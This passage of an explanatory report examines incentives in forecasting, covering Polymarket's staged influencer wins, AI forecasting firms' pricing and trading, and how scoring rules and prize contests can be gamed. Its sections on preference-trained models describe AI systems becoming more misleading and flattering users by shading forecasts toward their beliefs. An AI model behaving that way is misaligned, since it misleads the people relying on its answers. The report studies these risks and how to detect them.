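Reporting prices because they have just moved also mixes lasting news with noise. The jump in Trump's price after the debate, described earlier, soon mostly reversed, but a jump of almost the same size lasted after the attempt on his life in July. A producer who had to decide within minutes would have found both jumps equally newsworthy.

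Polymarket's own advertising had even less to do with accuracy. *They Looked Like They Were Getting Rich on Polymarket*, a *Wall Street Journal* investigation by Long, Ostroff and colleagues (2026), describes a college student, George Makihara, whose videos showed him placing 145 fake bets worth almost $410,000 between January and mid-May. In one, he appeared to win $100,000 because President Trump said the word "McDonald's".

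*Polymarket Says Its Markets Reveal The Truth* (Masnick, 2026) reports that the *Journal* found more than 1,100 such videos, about 70% of which showed bets that nobody had placed. Creators filmed themselves on a copy of the site whose address replaced the "l" in Polymarket with an "i". The Block's *Polymarket paid creators to stage fake winning bets on dummy sites* (2026) reports that the fake bets totaled roughly $1.9 million. In some videos, creators used doctored or outdated news coverage to show wins of about $900,000 on bets that would have lost $166,000.

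According to da Costa's *Polymarket Allegedly Paid Influencers to Stage Fake Wins*, Polymarket paid the creators $2,000 to $3,000 a month. Creators told the *Journal* that they sent their videos to the company, which asked for another take if a video was dull or obviously fake. Polymarket also paid people to repost short clips, but only if at least 60% of their audience was in the United States. The company told the *Journal* that it is committed to accurate and fair markets and will audit its promotional content.

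The videos misled viewers about their own chance of winning but did not directly change any market price. If skilled traders can bet freely against the new customers, the misleading advertising might even make prices more accurate, at the expense of the people who believed it.

### Models trained on what an audience prefers

An AI company can train a model directly on an audience's reactions. In *Moloch's Bargain*, El and Zou (2025) tested the effects of such training on two small open models, Qwen3-8B and Llama-3.1-8B. The models wrote sales pitches from Amazon product descriptions, campaign statements from candidates' biographies, and social media posts from news articles.

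A model wrote two messages for each item, and 20 simulated people, played by GPT-4o-mini, chose between them. El and Zou trained the model on the message most of them preferred. In a second version, called text feedback, the model also learned to predict the simulated people's reasons. The trained model then competed against the original on new items, while GPT-4o checked its messages for false or harmful content.

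The table gives the results for text feedback. A gain of 7.5 points means the audience preferred the trained model's message 57.5% of the time.

| Model and task | Gain in audience preference, points | Misleading messages before training | After |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen, sales | 0.5 | 0.9% | 1.3% |
| Llama, sales | 5.9 | 2.3% | 2.6% |
| Qwen, elections | 3.0 | 5.7% | 7.2% |
| Llama, elections | 4.9 | 5.1% | 6.4% |
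| Qwen, social media | 7.5 | 1.7% | 4.8% |
| Llama, social media | 2.4 | 7.8% | 5.5% |

The models became more misleading in five of the six cases, even though El and Zou had told them to stay truthful. Some of the changes were easy to miss. An article reported at least 78 deaths in a bombing, and a trained model's post gave the number as 80. Another model described a watch case as silicone when the product description didn't mention the material.

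The effect is less dramatic than the abstract of *Moloch's Bargain* suggests. Its figure of 188.6% more disinformation on social media is the rise from 1.7% to 4.8%. For sales and elections, the abstract pairs the gain from one training run with the harm from another. The link between winning and misleading was also loose, since Qwen's sales pitches became more misleading without becoming much more popular, and Llama's social media posts became more popular while containing less disinformation. (They did encourage harmful behaviour slightly more often.)

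On sales, real people agreed with the simulated audience, preferring the trained Llama model's product descriptions in 520 of 925 comparisons (56%). But El and Zou did not test forecasts, and both models are far weaker than those that companies now sell. A stronger model might find honest ways to please an audience, or it might mislead the audience more effectively.

Small changes are probably the most worrying for forecasts. If readers prefer a confident answer, training on their preferences could move a 62% forecast to 66%, just as it changed a figure of 78 deaths to 80. No single reader would notice, and detecting the difference would take hundreds of resolved questions.

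### Assistants that agree with the user

A chat assistant can adjust its forecast to each user. Users may give higher ratings to forecasts that match what they already believe. In April 2025, OpenAI withdrew a ChatGPT update because it had made the assistant flatter people, and the company said it had relied too much on short-term feedback.

Suppose an assistant's best estimate is *m*, the user believes *u*, and the assistant moves a fraction *a* of the way towards the user. If *m* is well calibrated, the user's expected Brier score worsens by

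*a*²(*u* − *m*)².

If an assistant's best estimate is 40% and it moves its answer a quarter of the way toward the user's belief, a user who believes 80% gets an answer of 50%, which adds 0.01 to the expected score. A user who believes 50% gets 42.5%, which adds less than 0.001. The loss is greatest for users whose beliefs are furthest from the best estimate, who have the most to learn from it.

A comparison with outcomes could miss this bias. If some users lean one way and others lean the other way, the assistant's average forecast may stay close to its best estimate. A better test is to ask the same question several times while stating a different opinion each time. Nobody has to wait for the outcome, and any consistent gap between the answers shows how much the assistant is moving towards the user. (A user's opinion can contain real information, so the test works best on questions where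 a stranger is unlikely to know more than the assistant.)

OpenAI began testing advertisements in ChatGPT in early 2026 and says that they do not influence its answers. That promise covers an advertiser's influence on particular answers, but advertising income still grows with use, which gives a company a reason to train its assistant to be pleasant to return to. Comparing the free version with a paid version without advertisements would not reveal the effect of this incentive if both run on the same model.

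The conflict would be stronger if a prediction market advertised next to a forecast and paid for each click. The company running the assistant would earn more when the forecast differed from the market price, as brokers do with the AI tools they supply. It could avoid this by refusing such advertisements next to forecasts.

### Whether public attention corrects bad forecasts

Attention has an advantage over the private payments that rating agencies receive. Everyone can see a public forecast, so anyone can show that it was wrong. Bickel and Kim could test The Weather Channel's forecasts because they were on its website. In *Comparing NWS PoP Forecasts to Third-Party Providers*, Bickel, Floehr and Kim later examined almost 13 million forecasts from the channel, another private company and the National Weather Service. The *Journal* exposed Polymarket's videos even though, as Masnick notes,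 the newspaper's publisher has a deal with Polymarket.

The Weather Channel did not archive its forecasts, so to check them Bickel and Kim had to save them every day for 14 months. Viewers had seen the same forecasts and the same weather, but they remembered the times when unexpected rain spoiled their plans. If Silver is right about the forecasters' motive, viewers' complaints helped cause the bias toward forecasting rain.

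Newspapers also name the most accurate economist of the year but rarely mention the worst, which Laster and colleagues see as a way to keep firms taking part in the surveys. Forecasters therefore risk little by being bold. If a forecast has a 10% chance of being right, and would bring 100 new clients if right and lose 5 if wrong, publishing it gains the forecaster 5.5 clients on average. The praise is also a poor guide to skill. Of the 38 firms with long records, four beat the *Blue Chip* consensus between 1977 and 1986, and none of those four did so again between 1987 and 1995.

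Posts on StockTwits were public, yet the worst accounts had more followers than better ones. In simulations with their model, Kakhbod and colleagues found that the platform could shift followers towards better accounts by tracking the quality of advice and making good advisers more visible. Public correction seems to work when someone scores all the forecasts and puts the results where the audience will see them.

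Chat assistants make this harder because their forecasts are usually private. Viewers of a broadcast all see the same number, but an assistant may give each user a different one. Researchers can ask an assistant the same questions and score its answers, but unless they also vary the opinions they express to it, they could miss what it tells people who have already made up their minds.

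## How AI forecasting companies earn money

Companies that sell AI forecasts are paid by people who want an answer (*A* in the terms above), rather than by an audience or the subject of the forecast. Customers pay the same fee whether or not the answer turns out to be right. FutureSearch and a founder of Preseen, another of the best-known firms, have also traded on AI forecasts (*S*). None of the firms seems to publish its revenue, so their prices, customers and trading results are the best guide to it.

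### What the companies sell

FutureSearch, which has a team of eleven, publishes its prices. New users get $20 of free credit and can then subscribe for $20 or $99 a month or buy credit in packs. FutureSearch's manual for programmers, *Forecast*, lists a low-effort forecast at $0.25 to $3 and a high-effort one at $2 to $5.

Scott Alexander spent $8 of credit on one question for Astral Codex Ten's *The AI Superforecasters Are Here* (July 2026), asking an AI forecasting system how likely it is that the rate of colds will halve by 2040. The system worked for five minutes, cited 212 sources and answered 7%.

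Preseen, a two-founder company in San Francisco, sells forecasts to institutions. A customer submits a question with a deadline, gets a probability about fifteen minutes later, and gets updates as news comes in. Agarwal (2026), who led Preseen's first round of investment, reports in *Better Forecasts, Better Decisions* that it has run pilots with a financial data and media company, some of the largest hedge funds and an asset manager, but gives no prices. Alexander names a third specialist, Mantic, whose bot was in the top ten of the Metaculus Cup in spring 2026 and again partway through the summer.

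Guodong Zhang, Zihang Dai and Manuel Kroiss, who helped found Elon Musk's xAI, launched Epochal, the newest firm, on November 24, 2026. According to Constantin (2026), in *Three xAI co-founders launch Epochal to teach AI to predict the future*, Zhang has put in $100 million of his own money, and the company has named no other investor. Its first product, Time Portal, shows an AI agent the web as it stood at a chosen moment in the past 30 years, so the agent can practise forecasting without seeing what happened next. Developers can use a limited version for free. In the longer term, Epochal aims to build a model that helps people make decisions, according to InternetUA's *ШІ зазирне у минуле інтернету, щоб передбачати майбутнє* (2026).

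All of these firms compete with general assistants such as Claude and ChatGPT, which forecast as one task among many. On a benchmark run by FutureSearch (2026), its best system averaged 0.116 on the Brier scale over 2,386 questions, and Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 averaged 0.120 on its own. The gap is statistically significant but small. FutureSearch's system combines several forecasts, including one by Claude Opus 5, so Anthropic is both a supplier to FutureSearch and a rival.

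A specialist whose forecasts score 0.004 better than those of an assistant its customers already have will struggle to charge much for that difference, so it needs something else to sell. Preseen has built its own dataset, which includes procurement records and diplomatic flight patterns, and FutureSearch lets customers run hundreds of questions in one request.

### What each way of charging rewards

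A company that charges per forecast earns more when customers ask more questions. FutureSearch was paid in 2026 for its forecast about colds, which nobody can score until 2040, and it would have received the same fee if its answer had been 17%.

Some questions never get an answer against which a forecast could be scored. In an example from FutureSearch's manual, a couple in Melbourne want to know how much to offer for a house. The system gives a 48% chance that the seller will accept $566,000 with a 90-day settlement and a 59% chance for $571,000. The buyers can make only one of the offers, so they will never learn whether the extra $5,000 raised their chance by 11 points. They can judge the service only by whether its reasoning sounds sensible.

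Credit charges rise with the amount of research, so they also reward the seller for doing more. FutureSearch defaults to high effort however many questions a customer sends, so 200 questions cost $400 to $1,000, compared with $50 to $600 if the customer asks for low effort. The manual points out the cheaper option, and the extra research may well be worth the money, but the customer can't easily tell whether it was.

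A flat subscription has the opposite problem. Each question adds to the company's computing costs but not its revenue, so the company gains when subscribers renew but rarely ask questions, and when it spends less on each answer.

People who use forecasts to find trades create another incentive. FutureSearch's *Find Profitable Prediction Market Trades* shows customers how to run a batch of market questions and keep those where the forecast differs from the price by more than 5 points. Suppose the price is correct on all 100 questions in a batch, and the system's errors have a standard deviation of 5 points. About 32 of the questions will still look like opportunities. A customer who gets 32 leads is probably more likely to come back than one who gets none, so a seller has little commercial reason to reduce this kind of error. (FutureSearch does advise customers to research the leads further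 before trading.)

Large contracts should be better for accuracy, since a hedge fund that trades on forecasts will notice if it loses money. A fund can also run a pilot, as Preseen's customers are doing, and score the results before it signs. But a fund would most like to buy a forecast that other funds don't have.

Epochal has $100 million from its founder, so it has no immediate need to please customers. Its first product is a tool for developers rather than a forecast. The main risk is that the tool returns a page from after the chosen date that reveals the outcome. A developer training a model would want to know about such a leak, but one who wants an impressive test score to show investors might not.

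### Selling a forecast or trading on it

A company that can forecast better than the market might still sell forecasts because trading profits can run out. According to Agarwal, Preseen's co-founder Theo Summer turned $35 into about $1.9 million on Kalshi in the seven months before the company existed, multiplying his money nearly fivefold a month on average. Astral Codex Ten reports that Alexander asked whether this could be repeated and was told it could not, because Kalshi has only so much easy money, the AI had already taken it, and other people with similar systems had started competing for the rest.

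Suppose a contract costs 60 cents and a forecaster knows the true chance that it pays out is 70%. The price rises by 1 cent for every 1,000 contracts people buy, everyone pays the final price, and each trader buys the amount that earns them the most given what the others buy. The table shows what happens as more traders get the forecast.

| Traders with the forecast | Final price | Profit for each | Profit for all of them together |
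|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 65.0 cents | $250 | $250 |
| 2 | 66.7 cents | $111 | $222 |
| 10 | 69.1 cents | $8.26 | $83 |
| 100 | 69.9 cents | $0.10 | $9.80 |

A forecast worth $250 to a trader who is the only one to have it is worth 10 cents to each trader when a hundred have it. Selling it more widely benefits the public because the market price ends up almost exactly right, but the seller can't charge for that benefit.

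In *A Monopolistic Market for Information* (1986), the finance economists Anat Admati and Paul Pfleiderer model a seller whose customers trade in the same market, so traders can infer part of the information sold from the price. The seller can earn more by adding a different random error to each customer's information. Customers with less precise information trade more cautiously, which makes the price less informative.

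*Selling and Trading on Information in Financial Markets* (1988) models a seller of information who can also trade on it. Each customer becomes a competitor, so a forecaster who doesn't mind risk earns the most by trading on the forecasts and not selling them. A forecaster who wants to avoid risk may prefer to sell, because customers then carry some of it. A small company with little money to trade may also prefer to sell.

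*Direct and Indirect Sale of Information* (1990) adds the option of running a fund. Customers invest money and share the profits but never see the forecast. This tends to earn the seller more than selling the forecast directly when market prices would otherwise reveal much of it, because the seller controls how much trading takes place.

An AI company could very easily add errors to its forecasts. Random errors with a standard deviation of 5 percentage points would add 0.0025 to a forecast's expected Brier score, and a standard deviation of 6.3 points would cancel FutureSearch's lead over Claude Opus 5. A customer would find it very hard to tell these errors from ordinary ones. The average forecast across all customers would still be accurate, because the separate errors would cancel out.

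Delay is even harder to spot. If the company in the example buys 5,000 contracts before sending its forecast, the customer still receives an honest 70%, but the price has already reached 65 cents and half the gain is gone.

### When one company does both

FutureSearch sells forecasts for finding trades on Kalshi and also trades there itself. FutureSearch (2026) reports that its Kalshi account started with $100,000 on June 9, 2026 and stood at $105,910 on August 11, when none of its 70 positions had settled. A simulated Kalshi portfolio that used the same strategy had gained 49.8% since late February, and a simulated Polymarket portfolio had lost 19.6% since late April.

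The $5,910 gain is about what FutureSearch would charge for 1,200 to 3,000 high-effort forecasts, so the account is probably worth more as advertising than as income. The company presents it as a demonstration. The account's positions and trades are public, so customers can see whether it holds a contract they are asking about.

Shares offer a clearer example of why a forecaster would sell its forecasts instead of trading on them. FutureSearch forecast the finances of the companies in the S&P 500 index in August 2025 and sold the forecasts to the public for less than four weeks. A paper portfolio based on them, which bought the shares that looked cheapest and bet against those that looked most expensive, had returned 27.5% by August 10, 2026, compared with 23.5% for the index. These figures leave out trading costs and dividends. A return of 27.5% on $100,000 is $27,500, which would hardly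 pay one salary. There is also so much trading in large companies' shares that a few hundred customers would barely move prices, so selling the forecasts would do little to reduce the forecaster's own trading profits.

A thin Kalshi market is the opposite case, as the table shows. A firm that both trades and sells forecasts is therefore likely to keep its best forecasts about thin markets for itself and sell its forecasts about shares more freely. A forecast sold about a small market may still be useful, but the sale suggests that the firm has already traded on it or doesn't think the trade is worth making.

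Trading profit rewards a firm for having an accurate estimate but not for telling customers that estimate, even though it looks like the purest form of *S*. In the example, the company holds 5,000 contracts at 65 cents. If its customers push the price to 69 cents, the holding gains $200. If the company tells them 80% instead of its actual estimate of 70%, and they push the price to 75 cents, it can sell the contracts for more than they are worth, a trick stock promoters have long used.

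A customer can ask whether the firm holds the contract, whether it traded before delivering the forecast, and whether it trades on the same forecasts it sells. FutureSearch's manual limits the probabilities it sells to between 3% and 97%, on the grounds that even near-certain outcomes leave some doubt, but its trading page in August showed forecasts as low as 1% and as high as 99%. The two ranges may come from different versions of the software. But if a contract costs 1 cent and the true chance is 1%, a forecast of 3% makes it look worth three times its price.

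None of this applies to the cold question or the Melbourne house, which have no market to trade in.

### Repeating the market price

An AI service can score well by repeating the market price, in which case the customer pays a few dollars for a number that Kalshi shows for free.

FutureSearch recommends in its manual that customers send the current price along with any question from a prediction market. In an earlier version of its system, one of six research agents looked up forecasts from markets and other forecasters. Using the price is sensible because it contains information that the system may have missed. However, it also makes it hard to tell what the system has added.

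Suppose the market's errors have a standard deviation of *σₘ*, the AI system's have a standard deviation of *σₐ*, and the correlation between them is *ρ*. Giving the AI some weight in an average with the market improves on the market alone only if

*ρ* < *σₘ* / *σₐ*.

If the market is typically off by 5 points and the AI by 6, averaging the AI's forecast with the market's can still reduce the error as long as the correlation between their errors, *ρ*, is below 0.83. At a correlation of 0.5, the best average gives the AI a weight of about a third and cuts the typical error from 5 points to 4.7. An AI that copies the market price has exactly the market's errors, so *ρ* is 1 and it adds nothing.

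The best available evidence fits the middle of that range. *AIA Forecaster* (2025) tested an AI system on 1,610 questions from a heavily traded prediction market. The system was slightly less accurate than the market price, but an average of the two was more accurate than the price alone, so the system's forecasts contained information that the price did not. However, this test doesn't measure how much the system's own accuracy depends on seeing the market price. A cleaner experiment would run one system twice on the same questions, once with the price and once with every mention of it blocked.

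A replay of the past web could make that experiment easier to run. Epochal ran its agents on 347 live questions from Kalshi and Polymarket, then ran them on the same questions some weeks later through Time Portal. Constantin reports a correlation of 0.98 between the two sets of forecasts. This shows that the replay is faithful, but not whether the forecasts were good, since agents that read the market price both times would also have made similar forecasts.

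Public benchmarks only partly separate skill from copying market prices. According to Epoch AI, ForecastBench mixes questions from prediction markets with questions it generates from data such as economic statistics and share prices. The generated questions have no prediction market price to copy, so a forecaster's score on them is better evidence of what it can do alone. On market questions, as described earlier, no system demonstrably beat the price it had been shown.

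A model can also learn to imitate the market during training. Levy (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning for LLM-based Event Forecasting*, trained small language models on Polymarket's 512 busiest yes-or-no questions, rewarding them for coming close to the market price regardless of what later happened. This avoids a problem with training on outcomes. If a fair die comes up six, training on the outcome rewards a model for having said 100% and penalises the correct answer of one in six. Levy also tested training on arithmetic problems with the right answers replaced by random outcomes drawn from them. In one of two runs, the model learned little more than how to format its answer.

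One of the trained models, with only 1.5 billion parameters, beat the much larger Claude Sonnet 3.5. But Levy measured success by closeness to the market price as well, so a model would have scored worse for correcting a mistake in the market. On a question that is already trading, the best possible answer by this measure is the price itself. A model trained this way might still be useful on questions that have no market, if it has learned how traders would price them.

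### Services built on the same models

After FutureSearch answered 7% on the cold question, Alexander also asked Preseen, which answered 8.8%. A human superforecaster said 5% to 10%, depending on how one read the wording. On a treaty between the United States and China to slow AI development, FutureSearch gave 1% and Preseen gave 2.2%.

Agreement like this is reassuring only if the services could have disagreed. Suppose each service's errors have a standard deviation of 5 points. If the errors are independent, the difference between the two answers has a standard deviation of about 7 points. If the errors have a correlation of 0.8, that falls to about 3 points, even though each service is no more accurate than before.

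FutureSearch's earlier system depended heavily on one model. It took the median of three forecasts, one from Google's Gemini and two from separate runs of Claude Opus. The median of three numbers always lies within the range of any two of them, so Gemini couldn't correct an error that both Opus runs made. On one question, whether xAI would have a top-ranked model in 2026, Gemini's forecast was 62% and the Opus forecasts were 78% and 82%, so the final answer was 78%.

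FutureSearch now adjusts each forecast to fit what its system has learned from thousands of others, a step it calls a world model. The company says this improved all nine of the forecasters it tested, four of them significantly. The step also keeps answers stable when customers repeat a question, which makes it harder to run a forecast ten times and publish the most flattering result. However, a mistake in the world model can affect many customers' forecasts at once. Customers can switch the step off, but that makes it easier again to pick the most flattering result.

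Forecasters may share an error about AI progress. Alexander writes that top human and AI forecasters have underestimated it every year. In the summer of 2026, they gave AI only a 5% chance of solving one of the Millennium Prize problems, a set of famous open questions in mathematics, that year. Alexander counts this among their failures. A customer who compared several services would have found that they agreed.

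Preseen says it tries to keep its agents' errors independent by having each agent work separately, using primary records. That should help more with errors that come from reading the same news story than with errors that come from the underlying model.

### Whether anyone has caught a company shading

There does not seem to be a documented case of an AI forecasting company skewing its forecasts to earn more. The concern is based on an analogy with stock analysts, rating agencies and forecasters whose income depends on attention. The analogy is reasonable because AI forecasting companies face some of the same incentives, but it isn't evidence that any of them has skewed its forecasts.

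Alexander argues that customers can trust AI forecasters more than prediction markets because the AI isn't after their money. Traders exploit loopholes in a question's wording, while an AI will answer the question the customer meant to ask. That is a real advantage, but the company that runs the AI does want the customer's money, and it chooses how to train the system and what to charge. FutureSearch similarly argues that its research is neutral and fully open because customers can read all of it. Reading it would expose a missing fact or a bad source, but would rarely show whether a 62% forecast should have been 57%.

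AI forecasting firms enter public tournaments, a restraint that share analysts mostly lacked. FutureSearch says it enters the same system that produces the forecasts it sells. A firm that slanted every forecast would fall in the tournament rankings, but it could avoid this by slanting only the forecasts that customers order privately, which no tournament scores.

The firms' public records are already somewhat selective. Agarwal's article of July 30 lists two tournament wins and a third place for Preseen. It leaves out that Preseen's bot was 40th in the Metaculus Cup, which was still under way when Astral Codex Ten reported the ranking that month. One unfinished tournament proves little, but a fund deciding whether to buy would have wanted to know about the ranking.

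## Paying forecasters by accuracy, and how that can be gamed

Customers who suspect a forecaster of slanting its answers could pay only for accuracy (*S* in the terms above). They could pay by score, offer a prize to the best forecaster, share their trading profits with the forecaster, or let forecasters earn money by trading. All four methods can reward something other than an honest probability, and a clever forecaster can often work out what that is.

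### Payment by score

Suppose a client pays $250 × (1 − Brier score) for a forecast, and the forecaster believes that the event has a 70% chance. The Brier score is a proper scoring rule, so an honest report earns the most on average:

| Report | Payment if the event happens | Payment if it does not | Expected payment |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | $187.50 | $187.50 | $187.50 |
| 70% | $227.50 | $127.50 | $197.50 |
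| 90% | $247.50 | $47.50 | $187.50 |
| 100% | $250.00 | $0 | $175.00 |

Someone who knows nothing about the question can say 50% and collect $187.50. Research that moves a forecaster from 50% to 70% adds only $10 on average, so nobody will do it if it costs more than that. Multiplying the payment by ten would make the research worthwhile, but the client would then pay $1,875 to anyone who said 50%.

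The client could subtract $187.50 from every payment. An honest forecast would still have the highest expected payment, because the deduction is the same whatever the forecaster reports. The forecaster who says 70% would then gain $40 if the event happens, lose $60 if it does not, and expect to make $10.

Many forecasters will refuse a contract under which they may owe the client money. If the client caps losses at zero, a forecaster who believes the event is 70% likely can expect 0.7 × $40 = $28 from reporting 70% and 0.7 × $62.50 = $43.75 from reporting 100%, so claiming certainty pays best. Someone with no idea whether the event will happen can also report 100% and expect $31.25.

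A more complex formula would not help. If a rule never charges forecasters and some report can earn money, a person who knows nothing can make that report and may be paid for it. A client who will not charge for mistakes must either pay ignorant forecasters or accept exaggerated forecasts.

### Stakes outside the contract

A forecaster may also gain or lose money from the event. Suppose the forecaster who believes the probability is 70% owns 500 contracts on the event and plans to sell them after publishing. If every 10 points added to the forecast raise the market price by 1 cent, reporting 80% adds $5 to the value of the contracts and lowers the expected accuracy payment by $2.50. With 5,000 contracts, the most profitable report is 100%.

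An outside stake can distort a report even if the forecast moves no prices. Suppose the forecaster will be twice as rich if the event happens, and an extra dollar is worth half as much to them in that case. The best report is then

0.7 / (0.7 + 0.3 × 2) = 54%.

A forecaster who understates the chance gets more money when they need it most. So the same shareholding can push a forecast up or down, depending on whether anyone trades on it.

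### A scoring rule that rewards false alarms

Sempere and Lawsen (2021), in *Alignment Problems With Current Forecasting Platforms*, showed that the scoring rule at Good Judgment Open, a public forecasting site, was not proper. The site averaged a forecaster's Brier score over time and multiplied the average by the share of the question's duration in which the forecaster had taken part.

In their example, an event has a 10% chance of happening in the next two weeks, and otherwise the question resolves "no" after a year. If the event happens, those two weeks turn out to be the question's whole life, so the early forecast counts in full. If it does not, they are only 2 weeks out of 52. The expected penalty for an early report of *p* is

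0.1(1 − *p*)² + 0.9 × (2/52) × *p*²

which is smallest when *p* is 74%. A forecaster who believes 10% therefore gets the best score by reporting 74%. On the same reasoning, someone who sees a 1% chance of an event on the first day of a two-year question, and none afterwards, should start at 88%.

Sempere and Lawsen doubt that people exploited the rule deliberately, but they found that forecasts of whether Thailand's prime minister would leave office started too high, as the rule would encourage. Forecasters may have learned from their scores to start high without working out why it helped. The site's top 2% could also earn the title of superforecaster, so the rule helped decide who counted as an expert.

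### Prizes for the top few

Organisers often prefer to give one large prize, which attracts more attention than many small payments and is simpler to hand out. But an honest forecast may not give a contestant the best chance of winning it. Lichtendahl and Winkler (2007), in *Probability Elicitation, Scoring Rules, and Competition Among Forecasters*, modelled forecasters who care about their rank as well as their score, and found that they should typically exaggerate their forecasts towards 0 or 100%.

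Witkowski, Freeman and colleagues (2021) give a simple example in *Incentive-Compatible Forecasting Competitions*. One contestant believes an event has an 80% chance, and a rival believes 90%. If both report honestly, the first contestant wins only if the event does not happen, which they think has a 20% chance. If the first contestant instead reports 91%, they win if the event happens, which they think has an 80% chance.

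The contestant does not even need to know the rival's number. If *F* is the chance that the rival reports something lower than the contestant does, the contestant's chance of winning is

0.8*F* + 0.2(1 − *F*) = 0.2 + 0.6*F*.

Raising the report raises *F*, so the contestant should report as close to 100% as possible. Reporting 99% worsens the expected Brier score from 0.16 to 0.196, but the contestant isn't paid for the score itself.

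Andrew Landgraf won a 2017 Kaggle contest to predict American college basketball games. He told Kaggle that he had built one model of the games and another of what his competitors would submit, then searched for the entry most likely to finish in the top five.

Forecasters have less incentive to distort their answers as the number of questions grows. Sempere and Lawsen simulated a perfectly informed forecaster competing against 30 others on five questions. The forecaster finished in the top three 13.5% of the time with honest answers and 17.3% of the time when distorting two of the five. With about ten questions, distorting one answer gained much less. Someone from Metaculus, replying to the 2020 forum post *Incentive Problems With Current Forecasting Competitions*, wrote that more than 20 questions is probably enough.

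Twenty questions may be enough to discourage exaggeration, but they are too few to identify the best forecaster. Nechepurenko and Shuvalov (2026) calculate in *Foresight Arena* that it takes about 350 resolved forecasts to have an 80% chance of detecting a Brier score 0.02 better than the market's. Luck therefore largely determines who wins a prize based on 20 questions.

### A lottery that makes honesty pay

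Witkowski and colleagues proved that no contest can make honesty strictly the best policy if the reports and outcomes fully determine the winner. A small change to a report often leaves the winner the same, so the contestant loses nothing by making it. They propose drawing the winner by lottery and giving more accurate forecasters better odds.

With *n* contestants, each one's chance of winning is

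1/*n* + (1/*n*) × (own score − average score of the others)

where the score is 1 minus the Brier score. A contestant cannot change the others' scores, so the best way to raise this chance is to raise their own expected score, which takes an honest report. In the example with the 80% and 90% believers, the first contestant has a 50.5% chance of winning by reporting 80% and a 48.7% chance by reporting 99%.

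Those two figures also show the weakness of the lottery, which is that accuracy barely affects who wins. Nobody's chance can exceed 2/*n*, so in a field of 100 a perfect forecaster facing very inaccurate rivals would win at most 2% of the time. Few people would do expensive research for such a small improvement in their odds.

Witkowski and colleagues therefore propose a second version, which holds a separate lottery for each question and gives the prize to whoever wins the most lotteries. As the number of questions grows, the best forecaster becomes almost certain to win. But in a contest between two forecasters, one whose Brier score is 0.02 better than the other's has only a 51% chance of winning each lottery, and needs about 1,800 questions for an 80% chance of the prize. The method also assumes that the questions are independent, and questions about the same election would not be.

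AI entrants create another problem for lotteries. Every contestant starts with a 1/*n* chance of winning, so a company that enters ten copies of its bot gets ten such chances. Ordinary tournaments that score people against the average have a similar weakness, because a contestant can open fake accounts and submit bad forecasts from them to drag the average down. To prevent either tactic, an organiser has to know who is behind each account.

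### Choosing questions, copying and keeping quiet

Tournaments can also make forecasts less useful even when no one misreports a probability. If a site ranks people by their average Brier score, they can improve their rank by avoiding hard questions. Someone with an average of 0.16 has an incentive to skip any question with a chance between 20% and 80%, even if they know the exact probability, because their expected score on it is worse than 0.16. Clients often need the most help with those questions.

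Sites that reward total points have the opposite problem, because people gain by answering everything. Sempere and Lawsen report that one of them, who was then in Metaculus's top 50, thought someone could reach the top 100 within a few months just by copying the crowd's median forecast. This copying makes the crowd slower to react to news, because new forecasts have to outweigh many old ones.

Contestants also have a reason to withhold information. Nine of Metaculus's top ten forecasters had commented on 21% or fewer of the questions they answered. One leading forecaster said they had commented less over time, especially in tournaments with cash prizes, after realising that sharing did not benefit them. A tournament on AI progress with a $50,000 prize started requiring three comments from each participant.

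Selective answering is easy to prevent when the forecasters are bots, because they can answer every question with little effort and organisers can require them to. Copying is harder to prevent. *Foresight Arena* scores an AI agent by how much its Brier score beats that of the market price, so an agent that repeats the price gets zero. This is a sensible rule, but agents can also score below zero. If an organiser pays cash for positive scores and doesn't penalise negative ones, agents will again be rewarded for exaggerating.

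### A share of the profits

A client who wants to make money from forecasts could hire a manager to trade on them and pay the manager 20% of the gains. The manager apparently earns nothing unless the client does.

Now suppose a manager with no skill buys contracts that cost 95 cents and really do have a 95% chance of paying out. When a contract pays, the gain is 5 cents and the manager takes 1 cent. The manager therefore expects 0.95 cents per contract. The client expects

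0.95 × 4 − 0.05 × 95 = −0.95 cents

and has simply handed over the manager's fee. It may take the client a long time to notice. If 100 such managers each bought one contract a week, about 51 of them would still have a perfect record after 13 weeks.

Foster and Young (2010), in *Gaming performance fees by portfolio managers*, proved that no pay scheme based only on returns can separate skilled managers from unskilled ones. An unskilled manager can imitate a skilled manager's steady gains by making bets that usually win a little and occasionally lose a lot, and their records look the same until the big loss occurs.

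Delaying the fee does not solve the problem either. Suppose the client holds back the manager's fees for 13 weeks and cancels them all if any contract loses. The manager still has a 51% chance of collecting 13 cents, so the expected fee falls only from 12.4 cents to about 6.7. If the manager also had to pay 20% of every loss, the expected fee would fall to zero, but many forecasters have no money to cover losses. Foster and Young conclude that postponed bonuses and clawbacks fail unless the client can also see the manager's positions and strategy. A client who saw an account full of 95-cent contracts could at least question the manager about them.

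A share of profits can also reward a manager for gains that did not come from forecasting. *LLM Trading Agents Earn Beta, Not Alpha* (2026) tested AI agents that trade shares and found that none had a significant alpha, meaning a return beyond what market exposure would explain. In 2020 Claude Sonnet 4.6 beat the S&P 500 by favouring growth stocks. In 2022 all six models lost less than the index because they held fewer shares. A simple trend-following rule made more than any of the agents, and a year of results from a single run was not enough to distinguish most of the models.

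### Accurate forecasters who lose money

Forecasters who trade with their own money bear their own losses, but their profit is an imperfect test of accuracy because it also depends on how they bet. *When do prophets profit in prediction markets?* (Gu, Kagan and colleagues, 2026) gives an example in which a forecaster is more accurate than the market but loses money. Nicole Kagan works for Kalshi, which earns more if people believe that good forecasters can profit there.

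An event has three possible outcomes. The forecaster divides $100 between them using the Kelly criterion, a rule that maximises long-run growth if the forecast is correct.

| Outcome | True chance | Price | Forecast | Money bet | Contracts | Expected payout |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 10% | 80 cents | 64% | $64 | 80 | $8 |
| B | 10% | 10 cents | 32% | $32 | 320 | $32 |
| C | 80% | 10 cents | 4% | $4 | 40 | $32 |

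The forecast is poor, with a total squared error of 0.92, but the market is worse, at 0.98. The forecaster can still expect to get back only $72 of the $100, because the Kelly criterion sizes bets as if the forecast were correct and so puts most of the money on A.

A forecaster can also make money while being less accurate than the market. Suppose a contract that pays $1 costs 50 cents, the event's true chance is 60%, and the forecaster says 90%. The forecaster is off by 30 points and the market by 10, but the forecaster buys and makes an average of 10 cents per contract. Someone who uses the 90% as a probability has a worse estimate than someone who uses the market price.

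Gu and colleagues then give a betting rule that does reward accuracy. In the version based on the Brier score, the number of contracts to buy is proportional to the forecast minus the price, and a negative number means betting against the outcome. For a yes-or-no question with forecast *f*, price *m* and true chance *t*, the expected profit before costs is

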